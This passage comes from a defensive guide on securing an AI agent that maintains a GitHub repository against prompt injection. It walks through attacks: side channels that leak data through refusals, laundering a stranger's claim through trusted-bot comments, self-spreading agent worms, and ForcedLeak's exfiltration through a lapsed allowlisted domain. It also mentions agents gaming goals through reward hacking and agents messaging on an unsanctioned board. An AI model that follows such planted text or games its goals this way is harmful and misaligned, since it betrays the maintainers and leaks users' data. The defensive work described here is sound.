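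A series of requests can reveal much more than a single one. If each has two possible outcomes, n requests can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns, or 1,024 for ten requests. An attacker could have the agent try a list of file names to learn which exist. The agent could also use a permitted tool, such as a calculator, to turn the results into a number before posting them, which would make the link between the results and the post harder to see.

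Chinaei's system, ARM, records each refused call and links it to the next call the agent makes. A policy can then stop that next call from sending anything out. The link is a guess, because ARM can't detect how the refusal affected the model. ARM will sometimes flag a harmless call, and it may miss an affected call much later in the run. It blocked the attack in a test with only three scenarios, one of which involved a refusal.

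The maintainers can reduce the leak at its source by giving the agent the same reply for a forbidden file as for a missing one, and recording the real reason in a log that only they can read. They can also attach the file's confidentiality label to the refusal. Under Kolluri and colleagues' rule for outgoing data, the agent then couldn't post a public comment that drew on the refusal. With uniform replies, though, the agent doesn't know why a call failed and may waste time retrying it. APPA instead shows the agent which remedies remain, which helps with legitimate work but reveals more to an attacker.

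### Rules for writing to memory

From these experiments, the maintainers could derive four rules for their agent's notes and summaries:

1. **Label at the time of writing.** Ordinary software saves each note's sources and integrity label in separate fields. A later check of the text comes too late, because the summary may have removed every sign of the origin.
2. **Keep the lowest label.** A note takes the label of its least trusted source. If the software can't tell which texts the model used, every text in the context counts as a source.
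3. **Require consent to raise a label.** A maintainer reads the note beside the original text and approves it for a stated use. The agent can't give this approval, and it lapses if the note changes.
4. **Allow deletion by origin.** The maintainers can find and remove everything that came from a particular source, including notes that the agent derived from other notes.

For deletion, each note needs a set of original sources. If the agent combines notes A and B into C, then

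sources(C) = sources(A) ∪ sources(B)

Suppose the agent's memory holds a note based on the stranger's issue, a note based on the contribution rules, and a weekly summary of both. When the maintainers discover that the issue was malicious, they delete the first note and the summary, then have the agent write a new summary from the remaining note. They also need to look for code changes and comments that relied on the deleted text, because these remain after the deletion.

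This kind of repair has had little testing. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing items that an agent derived from a bad one, or on what happens once the agent starts learning again. They also distinguish whether an item may be stored from whether it may influence an action. The maintainers can therefore keep the stranger's claim about the download server for reference, as long as it can't determine which address goes into the installer.

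### When most of the memory is untrusted

Under these rules, most of the maintenance agent's notes will probably be untrusted, because strangers write most of what it reads. Notes that combine several sources are even less likely to be trusted. If half of the agent's sources are trusted and each note draws on three of them at random, only 12.5% of the notes (½ × ½ × ½) are trusted.

According to the maintainers' inventory, the agent reads its notes at the start of every run, so a single untrusted note would make the whole context untrusted before the agent had done anything. Under the trusted-action policy, the software would then refuse every consequential call. The maintainers could avoid this by separating the notes into two sets, so that the software loads the trusted notes in every run and fetches the untrusted ones only when a task needs them.

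Some notes can be just an issue's number, which the agent can use later to fetch the issue again, along with GitHub's record of who wrote it. This requires an extra tool call, and the author may have changed the text in the meantime, but the agent avoids presenting a stranger's claim as its own knowledge.

The systems proposed by Louck and by Xu and colleagues are less restrictive than a label on the whole context, because they check only the memories that supplied a call's important values. An untrusted note about the download server wouldn't stop the agent from closing an unrelated issue. But these checks can miss a note that changes the agent's decision without supplying any value. NeuroTaint looks for this kind of influence in logs.

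The remaining drawback is the need for approvals. When Louck removed the mechanism that lets trusted parties raise a memory's authority, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 96% to 77%. It is unclear how often a real agent would find two such parties. A download address may appear in several official records, but a stranger's account of a crash usually has no independent confirmation, so a maintainer would have to judge it.

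The maintainers should therefore test whether the agent needs its notes, as they would for linked web pages. If it does about as well without the notes, they can switch the memory off, and the agent can still work from the issues, the code and the contribution rules.

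## Agent output that returns through other agents and public places

The maintenance agent can reread its own output even with its memory switched off. It posts comments under issues, and when it next opens one of those issues, it reads its own comments along with everyone else's. Its output can also return through a shared document, a web page, or another agent's reply. The maintainers' software can store a label beside each note in the notes folder, but comments are stored on GitHub's servers. GitHub records which account posted a comment, but not which texts the agent used to write it.

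### Bots that GitHub trusts by default

GitHub's integrity filter ranks most items by the author's relationship to the project, but it gives some bots the same level as maintainers. According to GitHub Next, a built-in list gives the "approved" level to GitHub's own bots, such as Copilot (its AI assistant) and Dependabot (which proposes updates to the libraries a project uses). GitHub also names github-actions, the account of its automation service, as one of these bots.

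Suppose the maintainers run the two workflows described earlier, a triage workflow set to "none" and a code workflow set to "approved". A stranger's false claim could then get past the filter in four steps:

1. The stranger opens an issue about a new download server. The issue's level is "none", so the code workflow never sees it.
2. The triage workflow reads the issue and posts a summary that includes the server's address.
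3. The comment appears under the account of a trusted bot, so its level is "approved".
4. The code workflow fetches the comments under the issue and receives the summary.

This chain is an inference from GitHub's documented rules, not a reported attack. It depends on which account posts the triage workflow's comments, which the maintainers can check by looking at a comment. A bot can also repeat outside text without any triage workflow. For example, a Dependabot proposal can quote a library's release notes, which the library's developers wrote.

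Code can return to the agent in a similar way. If the agent opens a pull request from a branch within the repository, the request counts as "approved" before any maintainer has read it.

### When software only assumes that a bot wrote something

The nearest published cases involve software that trusted the wrong account. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code action, which runs the coding agent on GitHub. The action was supposed to respond only to people with write access to the repository, but it also accepted any account whose name ended in the suffix GitHub gives to apps, on the assumption that an administrator had installed the app.

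The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains that anyone can register an app and use it to open an issue on any public repository. The researcher RyotaK did this with an issue that looked like an error message. Only one of the Claude Code action's two modes also checked that a human had triggered it. A list of named bots, like GitHub's, avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help when a genuine bot repeats a stranger's text.

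Lupin & Holmes' *Find Comment, Get Shell* (2026) reports a related flaw in the workflows of dbt, a tool for preparing data. A program with no language model in it searched for a comment that a bot had left earlier, then inserted its text into a command. The program didn't check who had written the comment, so a stranger could supply text that changed the command.

The same question arises with an optional feature of GitHub Agentic Workflows that keeps an agent's memory in a comment. Before a run, software copies a marked part of the comment into files. The agent edits the files, and the software then updates the comment. Maintainers who use this feature should post a comment with the same marks from an unrelated account and check that the software doesn't load it.

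### What a run's integrity level covers

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated October 1, describes two kinds of record that might close the gap. One is a footer on everything the agent creates, giving the workflow's name, a link to the run and often the number of the issue that started it. This helps maintainers investigate a suspicious comment. But a stranger can copy the footer, because it is ordinary text, and it has no field for how far to trust the comment. Maintainers can also switch it off, even though the draft requires every created item to identify its run.

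The other record is an integrity level for the run itself, which comes from the run's threshold. A run that may read everything has the level "none", as does a run with no filter. GitHub uses these levels to separate the files that agents save between runs:

| Level of the run | Saved files the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Merged | Those from merged runs |
| Approved | Those from merged and approved runs |
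| Unapproved | Those from merged, approved and unapproved runs |
| None | All |

The stranger's claim therefore couldn't reach the code workflow through a file that the triage workflow had saved. The one exception is files from before this system existed. The software puts them in the "merged" store, although GitHub acknowledges that nobody recorded where they came from. The maintainers should delete these files before they upgrade.

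According to the May 2026 version of GitHub's manual, the level of the run that produced an item does not affect the item's level, so a comment from a run at "none" can return as "approved". The run's level would prevent this only if the filter used it when the comment came back.

GitHub Next's formal model already contains a rule against this. An agent may write to a resource only if

L(resource) ⊆ L(agent)

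where L is the set of integrity tags. In the simplified tags used earlier, the triage agent has {n}, and an approved comment has {n, u, a}. The second set doesn't fit inside the first, so the triage agent shouldn't be able to produce an approved comment. To apply the rule to comments, GitHub could record which run posted each one and give the comment that run's level. Even then, the level would reflect only what the run could read from GitHub. An agent whose threshold was "approved" might also have read a stranger's web page.

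Until GitHub does something like this, the maintainers can lower the level of some items themselves. GitHub's software can add a chosen label to every issue and pull request that a workflow creates. If the maintainers list that label as a refusal label, those items drop to "none". This doesn't work for comments, which can't carry labels. The maintainers could put the bot's account on the block list instead, but that would hide everything else the account posts, including useful messages from other workflows.

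### Agent worms

Other people's agents may read the maintenance agent's comments too. If a stranger's text makes one agent repeat it, and the repeated text makes the next agent do the same, the text is an agent worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to two studies from 2024. Morris II used prompts that copied themselves from one AI application to another, and Prompt Infection spread through messages between agents. Neither attack persisted between sessions.

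Zha and Wang study worms that do persist, by means of what they call a persistent carrier. This is any file or stored state that keeps its content between sessions and can later put that content in front of a model, or another program that acts on it. Memory files, task lists, cached summaries and shared message logs can all be carriers. Four properties determine how dangerous a carrier is:

| Property | Possibilities |
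|---|---|
| What causes someone or something to read it | An automatic schedule, a user's request, or a local tool |
| Who can write to it | The agent, a program that summarises, an administrator, or an outside service that synchronises files |
| Where its content goes | To a model or an interpreter that acts on it, or only to a program that checks it |
| Order of events | Whether a read can follow a write, even much later |

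The agent's notes score badly on all four criteria. The agent writes them, and the software passes them straight to the model in every run. A spelling checker's log would matter much less, provided no model ever reads it.

To find carriers, Zha and Wang wrote a program that traces which files can reach a model's prompt, and it found 31 in three open-source agent frameworks. Of these, 26 entered the prompt as part of the user's turn and five as part of the system instructions. Agents followed planted text more often when it arrived in the user's turn, even though models learn to give system instructions more authority. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat the user's turn as a direct request and the system text as background, and that text near the end of the prompt has more influence. They describe the rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

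Their worm used the task lists that some agents check on a schedule. An agent read the attacker's message in a shared channel and saved part of it to its task list. At the next scheduled check, the agent read the saved text and posted it where other agents could read it. The worm needed no human action after the first message. It reached three agents in each framework and in a chain that mixed frameworks.

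The attack also passed from an agent with few permissions to one that could run commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's actions with its own permissions. A deployer therefore can't assume a message is harmless just because its sender has few permissions.

In one framework, Zha and Wang removed the agents' permissions in turn:

| Permissions removed | Did the text persist? | Did it spread? |
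|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Sending messages | Yes | No |
| Writing files | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

These experiments show that such worms are possible, but give little evidence of how well they would work today. Zha and Wang tested only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small and now old models. Both complied every time, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. The researchers ran all the agents in a controlled setting they had built, and withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes.

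### Stopping text when it comes back

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, targets a sequence of three events. An agent writes tainted text to a carrier, meaning text that an outsider supplied or influenced. A model later reads it, and the agent then does something with serious effects. Breaking any link stops the worm, so they choose the link that is cheapest to break for each kind of carrier:

- **Core instructions.** The agent can't change these files while it runs.
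- **Ordinary files.** The agent may write them, but the software refuses to show a tainted file to a model that can still take high-risk actions. A local program may read the file and return a limited result, such as whether its format is valid.
- **Memory.** Notes go first to a store that the software doesn't load automatically. They move to trusted memory only if they fit a fixed form and come from a permitted source.
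- **Messages, web pages and other outside text.** The agent may read them, but afterwards the software refuses high-risk actions or asks a person.

The rule for ordinary files is

tainted file + model reads it + high-risk powers → refuse

Suppose the maintenance agent saves a summary of a stranger's issue. It can still reload the summary to sort reports, but only if the software first removes its ability to post or change code.

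Zha and Wang prove that a worm can't complete the three-event sequence under this defence. The proof assumes that the software checks every relevant read and action, that labels survive between sessions, and that only something outside the model can clear a label. It also assumes that the untrusted inputs have been correctly identified. If the maintainers installed RTW-A but exempted GitHub's trusted bots, a bot's comment could bring a stranger's text back without any of these checks.

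They tried the defence on one of the three frameworks, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They report no disruption to legitimate work, but give no figures. The maintainers would probably notice some disruption, because the defence counts sending a message as high-risk, so their agent would need approval to reply once it had read a stranger's issue.

### When spread dies out

A deployer can't protect other people's agents, but it can reduce its own contribution to a worm's spread. Let R be the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. If m agents read each affected agent's post, and each has a chance p of passing the text on, then

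R = m × p

With invented values of m = 8 and p = 25%, R is 2. One affected agent leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the tenth round has 1,024. If better defences cut p to 5%, R falls to 0.4. The expected number of newly affected agents is then 0.4 in the first round, 0.16 in the second and 0.064 in the third. The total, including the original agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

which comes to about 1.7. The chance that the worm affects anyone at all in round k is at most Rᵏ, or about 1% by round five. As long as R is below one, this limit keeps shrinking towards zero.

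The spread can die out even if some agents pass the text on. If 60% of the eight readers never pass it on and the rest do so a quarter of the time, R is 8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.8, and the average outbreak reaches five agents.

Persistence raises R because a planted note can take effect more than once. If an agent affects 0.1 others a day and the note stays in its memory for 30 days, R is 3. If the maintainers remove the note after five days, R is 0.5.

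An average can also mislead, because an agent whose posts reach thousands of others could cause a large outbreak even if most agents affect nobody. A worm that dies out quickly may still have stolen data from the first agent it reached. Zha and Wang's chains don't give an estimate of R for real deployments, since they show only that each agent in a test could affect the next.

### Loops without an attacker

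Output that returns to an agent can also cause harm when everyone involved is honest. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which an agent pursuing a goal through repeated feedback causes harmful side effects. In their example, an agent meant to increase engagement on social media looks at its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and the toxicity of the posts.

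The maintenance agent could do something similar if the maintainers asked it to reduce the number of open issues. It might notice that issues close sooner when it asks for more details, because many people never reply. It would then ask everyone for details, and valid bug reports would close. Integrity labels can't catch this, because no outsider has planted anything and the figures the agent reads are correct. The maintainers would have to check a sample of closed issues themselves.

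An agent can also simply fail to stop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 public repositories for what they call infinite agentic loops. In such a loop, the agent's output keeps triggering more model calls, tool calls or runs, and no effective limit ends them. Their program first found 340 suspicious loops. A language model helped to narrow these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by reading the code. The 68 were in 47 projects:

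| Pattern | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Agents replying to each other | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation to another agent, or repeated evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those searched. The true share is probably higher, because the program could detect only loops it recognised in Python code. However, the researchers confirmed only that a limit was missing, not that each agent had run without end. The usual consequences would be high bills and an overloaded model service. In 19 cases, the conversation could also grow until it no longer fitted in the context.

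Many of these loops can end, but only when the model's output meets some condition. After each empty answer, one assistant added a message asking for a real one and called its model again, until it got usable text. Hou and colleagues don't count such an exit as a limit, because the model may never meet the condition. A fixed limit can also be in the wrong place. For example, limiting an agent to ten steps per call doesn't stop another agent from calling it forever.

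GitHub's limits on quantity have this weakness because they apply to each run separately. Suppose two agents answer every new comment under an issue, each run may post only one comment, and the platform lets one agent's comment start the other's run. At one comment a minute, the agents would post 1,440 a day without any run exceeding its limit. The maintainers need a limit on the whole exchange, such as stopping both agents after three consecutive comments without a human reply.

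### Choosing how to treat agent-written text

The maintainers have three rules to choose from, and they can combine them:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore events that the agent caused | An agent that triggers itself | Loops through a second agent; old comments that the agent reads in a later run |
| Label outgoing text with its least trusted source | A stranger's claim that returns as trusted | Text from agents whose deployers keep no such labels |
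| Treat all agent-written text as untrusted | Any agent's text passing as trusted | False claims that people copy from an agent's comment |

The software can easily ignore the agent's own events by comparing the account number behind each event with the agent's own before starting a run. If several workflows share one account, it also needs the record of which workflow posted the comment, or it will ignore the other workflows' comments too. This rule controls only what starts a run, so the maintainers also need one of the other two.

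To label a comment that the agent posts, the software can save the comment's number, the label and a fingerprint of the text in its own database. When the comment comes back, the software looks up the number and checks that the text hasn't changed. If it finds no record or the text has changed, it treats the comment as untrusted.

For the maintenance agent, these records would rarely be worth keeping, because most of its comments, like most of its notes, would be untrusted anyway. The maintainers could treat every agent's text as untrusted, including text from GitHub's own bots, and endorse the few comments they need. Labels would be more useful for an agent that reads only merged code and writes a list of changes for each release. Another agent could then use the list without waiting for approval.

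The maintainers have the same choice for direct messages between their own agents as they do for notes. The triage agent can send the code agent only an issue's number. A misled triage agent could still choose the wrong issue, but it couldn't add a stranger's text to the message.

These rules cover only the channels the maintainers know about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. An inventory can miss channels like this, so the maintainers should also restrict which network addresses and shared folders each agent can reach, including any they don't expect it to use.

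## Testing the classification and keeping it current

Each class in the maintainers' inventory implies something about how the software behaves. If the software blocks linked web pages, for example, no text from a stranger's page should appear in the agent's context. The maintainers can check this with markers, which are random strings that contain no instruction. They put a different marker in each channel, run the agent on typical tasks, and search the saved prompts for the markers.

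### A test for each class

The maintainers should work in a copy of the repository, using test accounts with the same rights as a stranger, a past contributor and a maintainer:

| Class | Where the marker goes | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | A page outside the permitted sites, an author's display name, the text of a test's output | The marker never reaches the context |
| Admitted and guarded against | The title and text of a stranger's issue, a comment | The marker arrives with an untrusted label and the right author |
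| Admitted as trusted | The contribution rules | A maintainer's marker arrives with a trusted label, and the stranger's account can't put one there |
| Return path | An issue that the agent will summarise in a note or comment | The marker still has its untrusted label when a later run reads the note or comment |

A missing marker doesn't prove that a block works, because the agent may never have followed the link. The maintainers can rule this out by running the same task with the block off and confirming that the marker arrives. They should then try other routes to the same text, such as a permitted address that redirects to the page, or an error message that repeats the page's title. Varying the wording adds little, since a fixed rule doesn't depend on it.

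Return paths are harder to test because the model may leave a random string out of its summary. The model is more likely to keep a marker that looks like a fact the summary needs, such as an error code in a crash report. If the model still omits it, the maintainers can check that the software lists the issue among the note's sources. Software may also shorten or encode text, so the maintainers should put markers at the start, middle and end of a long document and search for altered forms.

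### What AgentSecBench measures

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses markers to answer two separate questions: did the defence remove the marker before the model saw the text, and did the model do what the attacker wanted? It has three kinds of test:

- The user asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to output the marker.
- The retrieved records include another customer's secret, which is the marker.
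- A tool's result asks for an action that the user hasn't permitted.

Each attack has a harmless twin, which reveals whether the model would have produced the marker anyway and whether the defence also stops ordinary work. Alpay and Alpay ran eight tasks of each kind on two very small models, so each defence met 48 attacks:

| Defence | Marker removed before the model saw it | Attacks that succeeded |
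|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.5% |
| Delimiters around outside text | 0% | 43.8% |
| Filter by the record's owner | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Filter by permitted tools | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 54.2% | 4.2% |
| All of these combined | 100% | 0% |

The filters by owner and by tool each removed the marker in only one kind of test, hence the 33.3%.

With no defence, the models never followed the instruction in the document, even though it reached them every time. Someone who measured only attack success would have called that channel safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes a similar problem with WASP, in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases but agents often lacked the ability to finish them. WASP's developers call this "security by incompetence", and a more capable model could complete the attacks.

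Alpay and Alpay therefore split the attack success rate R into two parts. If q is the share of attacks in which the marker stays visible, then

R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed

where p_open is the success rate when the model can see the marker and p_closed is the rate when it can't. By this arithmetic, the filter for suspicious wording left the marker visible in 22 of 48 attacks, and two of those succeeded, which gives the 4.2%. A model that obeyed every visible marker would raise R to 46% without any change in the filter. The maintainers should track q as well as R, since q doesn't depend on the model.

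The benchmark misses secrets that the model paraphrases, and it records only the actions a model proposes, without running any tools. It also includes no attacks that adapt or span several turns.

### How much a clean result proves

The combined defence stopped all 48 attacks, but its true failure rate may not be zero. Alpay and Alpay's formula for the uncertainty, √(R(1 − R)/n), gives zero whenever R is zero, so it is no help here. It is better to ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean result would be surprising. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

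(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean attempts, and as high as about 6% after 48.

The assumption that attempts are independent fails against a persistent attacker. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works. Testers who try 300 wordings at random will miss it 74% of the time and then report a success rate of at most 1%. An attacker who finds that wording can reuse it and succeed every time. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt is likely to be better than their first. If the testers' 300 attempts are all variations on one idea, they amount to far fewer than 300 independent attempts.

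The bound is more useful for accidental faults than for deliberate ones. If the maintainers check 300 randomly chosen comments from ordinary runs and every label is correct, they can be fairly confident that the software mislabels at most 1% of such comments.

### Adaptive tests

A fixed set of attacks is handy for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. It is a poor guide to what a new attacker could do, because developers may have tuned the defence to attacks much like those in the set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which is the AI company Perplexity's answer to a US government request for information, warn that defences against known patterns often fail when an attack is open-ended and takes several steps. They want tests in which the attacks change in response to the particular defence. (Nasr and colleagues'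 adaptive attacks, described earlier, broke most of the defences they tried.)

For such a test, the maintainers would need to give the testers:

- the agent's rules, lists and labels, since a real attacker may learn them
- a copy of the agent to attack repeatedly, with the result of each attempt
- a harmless goal that software can check, such as making the agent post a marker under the wrong issue
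- a fixed number of attempts, so that results before and after a change are comparable

Maintainers should also record how far each attack got. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a scheme with four outcomes: the model refuses, the model passes on part of the malicious content, the agent's software intercepts the attack, or the attack gets through. A single attack success rate merges the first three. If 100 attacks fail and the model refused 95 of them, the maintainers have learned very little about their limits on tool calls.

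Deployers can test the limits their software places on tool calls by replacing the model with a short script that requests every forbidden call, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. If the software refuses them all, the result will still hold if the deployer later switches to a weaker model.

### Attacks that take more than one session

*AgentSecBench* would not detect a false note that causes harm weeks later. According to *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026), most benchmarks test whether an agent does something harmful after reading one malicious input. The paper's benchmark, ClawTrojan, covers attacks in which an agent's software lets outside text become a lasting instruction. It labels both the step that saves the text and the later harmful action, so a defence can get credit for stopping either.

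Attackers can also spread an injection over several steps of a long run. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) pairs runs that contain such staged injections with clean runs of the same tasks, and judges each consequential message or tool call before the agent carries it out. Evaluators can then measure how many harmful steps a defence blocks and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. The attack plans are fixed before each run, so this isn't an adaptive test either.

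A memory test for the maintenance agent needs at least three runs. In the first, the agent reads an issue that contains a marker and saves a note. In the second, it does unrelated work that makes the software compact or reorganise the notes. In the third, it retrieves the note for a task that calls for a code change. The label has to be correct at every stage, and the software should refuse the change or ask a maintainer.

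### Signs that a class is wrong

Some mistakes appear only once the agent is in use:

| Sign | Likely cause | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps missing valid bug reports | The filter is too strict | A log of removed items |
| A consequential call traces back to an outsider, and nobody approved it | The inventory missed a channel or trusts it too much | A record of each call and the sources behind it |
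| A text's label has risen, and nobody consented | The software lost the origin, or a list changed | A history of labels and approvals |

A filter that is too strict is also a security problem. *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that overly broad rules lead teams to weaken the filter or switch it off.

GitHub's log of removed items is a good example of the evidence the maintainers need. For each item, GitHub records the server and tool that returned it, the author's account name and relationship to the project, the item's integrity tags, and the reason for removing it. One command downloads only the runs in which the filter removed something. The maintainers could review 50 removed items each month. If 20 are valid bug reports from newcomers, the threshold is too high for that workflow, or someone needs to approve reports sooner.

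Strangers' comments that wrongly passed the filter don't appear in the log of removed items. To find them, the maintainers need to start from the agent's actions. They can pick some of the agent's recent code proposals and comments, list everything it had read before each one, and check the author and label of every item.

Labels can also rise because of a change the maintainers never saw. GitHub combines each workflow's lists with any lists stored for the whole repository or organisation. If a colleague adds a contractor to the organisation's list of trusted users, the contractor's comments rise to "approved" in every workflow that uses the filter, even though no workflow file has changed. The maintainers therefore need to review the combined lists, not just their own file. Shared lists are still useful because they let a security team block a stolen account everywhere at once.

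### An expired domain at Salesforce

An allowlist can become wrong without anyone editing it. In 2025, the security firm Noma demonstrated this on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, with an attack it called ForcedLeak. Salesforce customers can put a form on their websites for people interested in their products, and Noma planted instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, the agent followed the instructions and sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but its registration had lapsed, and Noma had bought the domain for about five dollars, as O'Reilly recounts.

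This list controlled where data could go, not what the agent could read. Salesforce Ben, a Salesforce news site, quotes Noma as saying that the lapsed domain had become a trusted route for taking data out. A list of sites that an agent may read can fail in the same way, because whoever buys a lapsed domain can put anything on a page that the software still treats as approved.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, and Salesforce deployed its fix on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce took back the domain and now lets its agents send output only to addresses on a trusted list. This limit is sensible, but someone must keep the list up to date.

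The longer the list, the more likely it is that some domain's registration will lapse. If a list has 40 domains and each has a 1% chance of lapsing in a given year (invented figures), the chance that at least one lapses is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. For each domain, the maintainers can record why the agent needs it, who owns it and when the registration ends. Software can then drop any domain whose registration has changed, or that no maintainer has confirmed in the past few months. The agent might lose access to some useful documentation for a while, but the maintainers would notice the loss much sooner than they would notice a change of owner.

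### When to take a new inventory

Some events should lead the maintainers to repeat part of the inventory or its tests:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new version of a tool or its description | Find out who can write to each field, and test each with a marker |
| An update to the agent's own software | Compare the saved prompts from before and after, looking for text from new sources |
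| A change in who can write, such as a private repository becoming public | Reclassify everything those people can write to |
| A new permission, such as access to another repository | Reconsider which inputs are worth admitting |
| A new memory feature, or a second agent that reads the first one's output | Add the return path and test it |
| A different model | Repeat the adaptive test, and check whether the agent still needs each input |
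| An incident, or a marker in the wrong place | Find out why the inventory missed the channel, and look for others like it |

The maintainers can automate some of this. For example, a release check could block any update that adds text to the prompt from a source that isn't in the inventory.

They also need a regular date for a full review, since nobody may notice when a domain lapses or colleagues change their habits. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) warn that careless insiders may paste unchecked text into files that an agent reads. They advise organisations to examine how trustworthy their input channels are and how much damage would follow if that assessment were wrong. Without a fixed date, the review is easy to postpone. O'Reilly's article compares this to the normalisation of deviance, in which each day without an accident makes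 the next risky connection seem safer.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

AWS comes closest to asking for an inventory of inputs. It describes five levels of maturity:

| Level | How the deployer handles inputs |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Checks the user's messages at most, and trusts everything else |
| 2. Emerging | Uses a filter, mostly on the user's messages |
| 3. Defined | Lists every input surface and assigns a check to each |
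| 4. Proactive | Tunes the filters on labelled examples from real use, and keeps tamper-evident records of their decisions |
| 5. Optimized | Tunes the filters automatically on a schedule, and retrieves content only from approved sources |

The third level is a good minimum, and many deployers probably haven't reached it. But most of AWS's checks are filters that judge the text, and attackers can get around them by rewording it. AWS doesn't restrict the agent to approved sources until level five, although the maintainers could write that rule on their first day and it would protect them more reliably than a well-tuned filter. The levels also don't cover who can write to each surface. AWS wants the records to include the inputs themselves, so the maintainers should make sure the agent can't read those records, or a stranger's text could reach it again through the log.

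OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its top ten for applications built on language models, according to O'Reilly. It has a separate list for agentic applications. Such lists help a deployer decide which attacks to test for, but someone still has to work out which of the agent's inputs an attacker could use.

The US government has so far given more attention to agents that misbehave on their own. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked for information on how to secure agents but gave no guidance. Perplexity's paper and the one by Hayum and colleagues are replies to that request. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order now has federal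 agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say that deployers may also apply them. Several would suit the maintenance agent, such as limiting network access to a strict allowlist, keeping communication between agents to intended channels, and testing the controls by attacking them before relying on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also suggest placing canaries, which work much like markers, to detect agents that gain access outside their bounds. Before restarting an agent after an incident, operators should check that the allowlists for outgoing traffic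 still work.

However, the practices deal with "uninstructed" actions, and a footnote counts anything caused by a prompt injection as instructed. Excluding injections makes sense for a document about agents that depart from their orders, but an operator who finds a private file in a public comment may not know whether a stranger's text caused the leak. To find out, the operator needs a record of what the agent read and who wrote it.

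Later that month, NIST addressed prompt injection more directly in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, with minimal and temporary access and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and admits that current technology doesn't meet every principle. The maintainers could start by giving their triage and code workflows separate accounts so that they can tell which workflow posted a comment, though they would still need a label for the text the comment came from.
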